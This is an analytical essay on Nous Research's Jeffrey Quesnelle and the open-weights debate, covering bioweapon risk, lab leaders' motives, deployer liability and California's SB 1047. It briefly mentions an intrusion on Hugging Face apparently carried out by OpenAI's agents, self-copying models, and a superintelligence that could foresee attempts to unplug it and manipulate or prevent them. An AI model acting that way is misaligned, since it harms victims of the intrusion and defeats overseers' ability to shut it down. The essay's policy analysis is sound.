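Defence may be harder in biology. Amodei's example in the Anthropic statement is a model that helps someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. A defence would take years even in the best case, because people have to make and distribute vaccines. Potential victims would gain little from having the same model as the attacker, just as owning a gun does not protect anyone from an infection. Amodei thinks attack is at least as likely to win as defence, and he wants tests before release to settle the question. Quesnelle's comparison holds only if defence keeps up in every field where an attack could be catastrophic, and success in computer security cannot establish that.

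Open weights would end the monopoly on the model, but companies with more computing power would still have an advantage. Suppose a student and a large cloud company download the same weights. The student can run one copy slowly, if it fits on the student's machine at all, while the company can run a hundred thousand copies day and night. The OpenAI incident gives an idea of how much this matters, because the agents mainly responsible used an exceptionally large amount of computation to reason, and by sharing their findings they achieved far more than any one of them could have alone. Open weights might even increase the advantage, since the company with the most chips could also use everybody else's models for free. Nous planned to address this by pooling privately owned GPUs, but the pool would have to rival the labs' data centers.

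### The charge against lab leaders

Quesnelle was more critical of the people who run the labs. He told Habibian that "someone like the Anthropic CEO" always seemed to say that AI was so dangerous that he should decide who gets to work on it. According to Quesnelle, the CEO's conclusion was always that his own company should continue because its people were "the only ones who can be trusted to do so", never that everyone should stop. Quesnelle said he would find the worry more believable if someone proposed to outlaw AI or put it under government control, and to bar everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic from the field. "Your equity goes to zero", he added, predicting that the labs would then decide some AI was acceptable.

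The suspicion is reasonable, but the test is too strict. Someone can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that others will build it regardless, as Amodei does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Quesnelle also thinks that nobody can stop it. He asked himself whether it was hypocritical to worry about the long-term risks and keep working on AI, and answered that the technology exists and people can only work within the time they have been given. Amodei could give the same answer, but he wants careful companies to stay ahead, while Quesnelle wants nobody to be ahead.

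In a statement on open weights published on July 27, 2026, Amodei responded to the accusation that he wants to keep others out. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", called the ones without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This position differs considerably from Quesnelle's paraphrase. But Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, both of which would hold back Anthropic's competitors. Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei could sincerely support these measures while Anthropic profits from them, and nothing in his statement could rule that out.

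Pacing the Frontier, a statement published the next day, concerns the labs' own work. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". So people at the labs have now asked for limits that would bind them too, which Quesnelle said never happened. But the request is cautious. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they do not call for a stop or a pause, and they argue that no company or country can slow down alone.

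Two companies did slow down on their own, at least briefly. OpenAI delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, a form of training by trial and reward, after the Hugging Face intrusion. Then on November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the time would go mainly into protecting the weights and improving the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. This is the most direct counterexample to the charge that the labs never stop, because Anthropic gave up time in a close race. But the sacrifice was small by Quesnelle's standard of letting equity go to zero. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days earlier, and its shares rose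 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading doesn't reveal Amodei's motives.

Quesnelle's second objection would hold even if every lab leader were sincere. "What if I get hit by a bus and someone else takes over?" he asked. He also asked what would happen if the person in charge turned out not to be good. A new chief executive can cancel a delay that the previous one ordered. A successor could also abandon Amodei's promise that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

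Amodei's proposals for outside control come closer to an answer. In September he committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In November he called for laws requiring such evaluators, along with testing by government agencies or licensed organizations. Karpf had criticized the voluntary version in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei means well, but says supervisors inside banks work only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the lab's staff will eventually apply for jobs there, and that they are hardly independent if the lab's funders pay them well. A law with real penalties would address much of this criticism and would also survive a change of chief executive.

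Karpf agrees with Quesnelle that good intentions are not enough, but he wants the government to enforce the rules. Quesnelle, by contrast, told Habibian that central control of AI often leans toward authoritarianism. Karpf also rejects the premise that Quesnelle and Amodei share, writing that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation changes what companies can profitably build.

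Open weights pass the bus test in one respect, because downloaded Hermes models would keep working if Quesnelle left Nous. But Nous has a commercial stake in open models, and the rules that the July letter opposed would have hurt its business. If profit is a reason to doubt Amodei's warnings about open weights, it is also a reason to check Quesnelle's claim that they are safe.

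## His answer to safety critics: hold the person who deploys the AI liable

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can see what people ask of it, refuse dangerous requests and switch it off. Once the company publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, people can train the refusals away, and the company can't see what they do with the result. Quesnelle replies that the law should hold responsible whoever puts an AI to use, much as it holds a dog's owner responsible for a bite.

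### What the critics fear

Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which this happened while users were adapting a model for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. Closed models have weaknesses too, but The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* calls their misuse "at least partially manageable".

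The fear is greatest in biology. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that can significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over many possible years. In most of them few people or none would die, but in a rare one a pandemic would kill millions.

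Greenblatt guessed that the open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An added 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching his total would require an added chance nearer 0.3%, or some pandemics worse than COVID. His estimate depends heavily on how many even slightly competent people want to attempt an attack that could cause such a pandemic, which nobody knows. He also assumed that closed models would have good safeguards. If attackers could easily get the same help from a closed model, publishing the weights would add fewer deaths.

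Greenblatt nevertheless thought that publishing these models would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance of AI taking over from humans at roughly 30%. Open weights help safety researchers outside the labs and show the public what AI can do. He thought this would probably reduce the risk of a takeover enough to outweigh the deaths. But he called the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, so he would not campaign for release. He advised people who worry mainly about a takeover not to campaign against it either.

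The benefit is the weaker half of Greenblatt's calculation. One commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, which would give them most of the benefit at less risk. Greenblatt also expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could copy themselves and survive on their own. METR's finding that AI has already helped Anthropic improve its models much faster suggests that the best closed models are close to meeting the first condition, if they haven't already. Open models follow within months, so his post gives little support to publishing the strongest models of late 2026.

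### Release in tiers, or wait for a disaster

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on safety tests. Most models would stay free for anyone to download. If a model crossed an agreed danger threshold but was valuable to science, vetted researchers could download it, as approved scientists can get medical data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, without access to the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without them.

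Such a system works only if nearly every developer joins. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek freely published an update to R1 that, according to Özcan and colleagues, scored higher on general benchmarks. Vetting also requires someone to decide who counts as a researcher, and Quesnelle objects to that kind of gatekeeping.

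In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander recommends waiting. He is neutral on open weights and doubts that they will last. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first AI-assisted attacks should therefore be small, and he expects governments to panic and ban open models after them. He is also reassured that the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks without state backing is zero.

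Alexander himself acknowledges the main objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might not be a small attack in time to serve as a warning. Another problem is that a ban after the first attack could stop the next release, but anyone who wanted the model used in that attack could already have a copy. Waiting is much safer with a closed model, because its owner can switch it off the same day.

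### The dog rule

Quesnelle told Habibian in March 2025 that he was less worried about the short term, because AI is "just going to be a magnifier for people's leverage" and society already has ways to deal with people who do harm. He proposed "the dog rule": "If your dog bites somebody, you're responsible." He argued that people who had to answer for everything their AI did would be careful and look for the safest system. Some would still build a rogue AI, he said, and the authorities would have to hunt them down, as they do when someone drives to another city to commit a crime.

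He likes the rule because no central authority has to design safety measures. Legislators don't know every way an AI might go wrong in a warehouse or a law office, but the people who run those places may, and liability gives them a reason to use what they know. The economist Steven Shavell made a similar point in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He found that liability works well when the people taking a risk understand it better than a regulator does, and that it saves the cost of supervising people who never cause harm. He also found that regulation works better when those who cause harm couldn't pay for the damage or would probably escape a lawsuit.

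Much of the rule is already law. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape a California AI bill, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the common law has no exemption for harm done by a computer. But in an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that someone was careless. In many American states, a dog's owner is liable for a bite even if they took every reasonable care. If Quesnelle means the dog comparison literally, he is proposing a stricter rule than most AI users face today.

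He is less clear about who should be responsible. He began with someone who creates an AI and gives it access to the outside world, but ended with "Everyone who deploys an AI is accountable." A closed lab that runs its own model fits both descriptions. Nous publishes Hermes and strangers run it, which makes Nous like the dog's breeder, whom the rule doesn't mention. Under the second wording, Nous would owe nothing if a stranger's copy did damage.

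### Nous's Photoshop argument

The dog rule applies after harm is done. Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics*, a company essay from the 2024 election season, argues that wide access also prevents harm. The company writes that many more people would be fooled by doctored pictures today if only Adobe and a few others had had access to Photoshop in 2012. People have learned to doubt photographs because they know anyone can edit them.

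That is plausible for fakes, since people who doubt what they see are harder to fool. It does not apply to a virus, which infects people however familiar they are with biology software. On that risk, the company argues that dangerous information is already in books and search engines, and that language models will no more create bioterrorists than "celebrity cookbooks have created Michelin-star chefs."

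Unlike a cookbook, a language model can tell a cook why the sauce has just split. The Counterfactual reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, and that people in Anthropic's trials did 2.53 times as well on relevant tasks with Claude Opus 4. Both results concern practical help that a book doesn't give, though neither shows that an amateur could complete a weapon. The results come from 2025 models, and AI has improved a great deal since.

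### When liability works

Suppose an accounting firm with $5 million in assets lets an AI agent manage its clients' files. The agent has a 1-in-100 chance of destroying records worth $200,000, and a $1,000 backup system would prevent the loss. The clients know whom to sue. Without the backup, the firm would pay an average of $2,000 in damages, so it buys the backup. Most of the damage that AI agents do in ordinary business is probably of this kind, and Quesnelle's rule works well for it.

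Suppose a $1,000 precaution removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $1 million, so the precaution is worth a thousand times its price. But a deployer with $100,000 can't lose more than that, and the authorities may never find out who caused the harm. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the deployer's expected payment is 0.001 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $50, so a deployer who thinks only about money will skip the precaution.

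| Deployer's assets | Chance of getting caught | Expected payment | Pays $1,000 for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | $50 | No |
| $100,000 | 100% | $100 | No |
| $2 million | 50% | $1,000 | Breaks even |
| $1 billion | 50% | $500,000 | Yes |

Better policing hardly changes the result for the deployer with $100,000. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof, because they cannot pay what a court would order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that they take too little care, engage in too much risky activity and have little reason to buy insurance. Liability therefore works better on rich companies such as OpenAI than on the individuals and small groups that Quesnelle wants to have access to the same AI.

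The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates both problems. OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage, and it came forward. Until it did, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. A stranger running a downloaded model would have had good reason to stay silent.

Quesnelle mentions punishment, and prison can deter people who have no money to lose. But it won't stop an attacker who expects to escape or is willing to die. Quesnelle said that crimes like the one in another city are rare and that "we deal with it when it comes." That attitude makes sense when each crime does limited damage, but not when one could start a pandemic.

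### Insurance and duties for developers

A government could require deployers to carry insurance. An insurer that had to cover the whole $1 billion would charge about $1 million, and far less to a customer who had taken the precaution, so the deployer would spend the $1,000. But the insurer would have to check what people run on their own computers, and attackers wouldn't apply for a policy. Some insurers have already started to exclude AI from their liability cover. If the insurer couldn't verify the precaution, it would charge the full premium, and most individuals couldn't afford to run powerful models.

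The alternative is to give developers duties, because they can take precautions that nobody else can. Greenblatt thinks that leaving dangerous virology data out of a model's training might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, but a rule that makes only deployers pay gives the developer no reason to leave it out. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for developer liability that extends to catastrophes. His 2024 paper proposes extra damages when a small accident could easily have been a disaster, so that a company pays while it still has the money and a court still exists to order it.

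Developer liability burdens open developers more than closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that closed labs can comply more easily because they control their models, while open developers would face uncertain claims over what strangers do with theirs. By August 2025 people had shared 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen, and neither Meta nor Alibaba could have vouched for them all. If the law made them try, they might stop publishing their models, and users would have to rent their AI from a few companies.

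The essay also offers a useful supplement to Quesnelle's rule. Many organizations besides the developer can block an attack, including software companies that fix vulnerabilities and laboratories that make DNA to order. Greenblatt thinks stricter checks on DNA orders and customers could eliminate most of the biological risk from models that help amateurs, though not from models that can design new weapons. Those checks would apply whichever model an attacker used and wouldn't require anyone to keep weights private.

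AI Frontiers wants confident evidence of danger before governments restrict open models. In their July 2026 letter, Microsoft, Nous and the other signatories similarly ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is a good standard for harms that happen often enough to count, but the first conclusive evidence of a pandemic risk could be a pandemic. The essay's judgment that the best models gave attackers "only negligible advantages" also predates the 2026 leap in hacking ability. But AI Frontiers would accept a law requiring developers to get outside evaluations before release and to document their decision. Unlike Quesnelle's rule, such a law would put a duty on a model's publisher.

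### The California bill

Quesnelle opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, the best-known attempt to impose such duties. In September 2024 he signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. In his own comment he called the bill "bad legislation", compared it to American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, and wrote that Nous had begun moving its offices out of the state. Shivani Mitra, then Nous's chief executive, wrote separately that the bill was "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies."

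The letter warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development". Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* went further, predicting that the bill as first introduced would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models".

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. A retrained version of such a model counted as a new covered model only if the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. Nous was far below these limits. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. Its Consilience model, with 40 billion parameters and a planned 20 trillion tokens, would therefore have needed about 4.8 × 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the main threshold.

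Developers of covered models had to write a safety plan, protect the weights and be able to shut the model down. They could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so publishing weights did not in itself break the law. The bill did not count harm from information that ordinary people could reasonably find elsewhere, which answers Nous's point about books and search engines. The attorney general could sue, and fines for the most serious violations could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. From the New World objected that developers could be prosecuted for felony perjury. An earlier draft did allow this, but the legislature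 removed the provision before the final vote.

So the final bill would not have outlawed open-source AI in general, but the warning was partly true for the largest models. Developers would have had to consider what a model could do after other people had modified it. If a model's refusals were all that kept it from helping with a weapon, its developer would have struggled to justify publishing the weights. Representative Zoe Lofgren, quoted in Reason, predicted that developers would "stop releasing open-source models." That would have hurt Nous indirectly, because it depended on Meta's open models. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told a sceptical audience at the startup investor Y Combinator that he supported open source, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

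Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. Like Quesnelle, he was concerned with how people use AI. But he also wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", while the dog rule assigns liability only after harm has occurred. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

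SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions before release, and only against catastrophes, whereas Quesnelle's rule makes the deployer liable afterwards for harm of any size. A state could adopt both, since each covers cases the other misses.

### Superintelligence

Quesnelle offered the dog rule only for the short term. On superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than any human at every intellectual task, he told Habibian he was "still undecided". He did not play down the danger. People ask why nobody would just unplug such an AI, he said, but it could foresee the attempt and manipulate them or prevent it. He would be more concerned if he saw the world "from a purely materialist, reductionist perspective". But he is a devout Catholic and believes that "everything will ultimately be alright". (The transcript also gives him a joke that nobody would notice if an AI turned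 everything into paperclips, but the speaker labels appear to be swapped there, and the joke is probably Habibian's.)

He was candid that his confidence comes from his faith, but that gives critics who don't share it no reason to expect a good outcome. Even a believer can think everything will be all right in the end and still expect terrible things to happen first. His faith also isn't a reason to prefer open weights, since it would be just as reassuring if a few closed labs held all the AI.

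The dog rule doesn't work here either. An owner can keep a dog on a leash, and after a bite the victim can still sue and a court can still hear the case. If Quesnelle is right that a superintelligent AI could outwit anyone who tried to stop it, the deployer could not control it, no matter how much money was at stake. It might also pursue aims that no human had given it, so it would no longer magnify what people want.

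Some arguments for open weights address loss of control without relying on faith. Greenblatt argues that open weights help outside researchers study how to prevent it. Alexander argues that the best open model is about six months behind the closed ones, so if the labs had already learned to control their own AI, they would have about six months to prepare before a dangerous open model appeared. Quesnelle can't easily use Alexander's argument, because he wants everyone to have equal access to the strongest AI, which would eliminate that delay.
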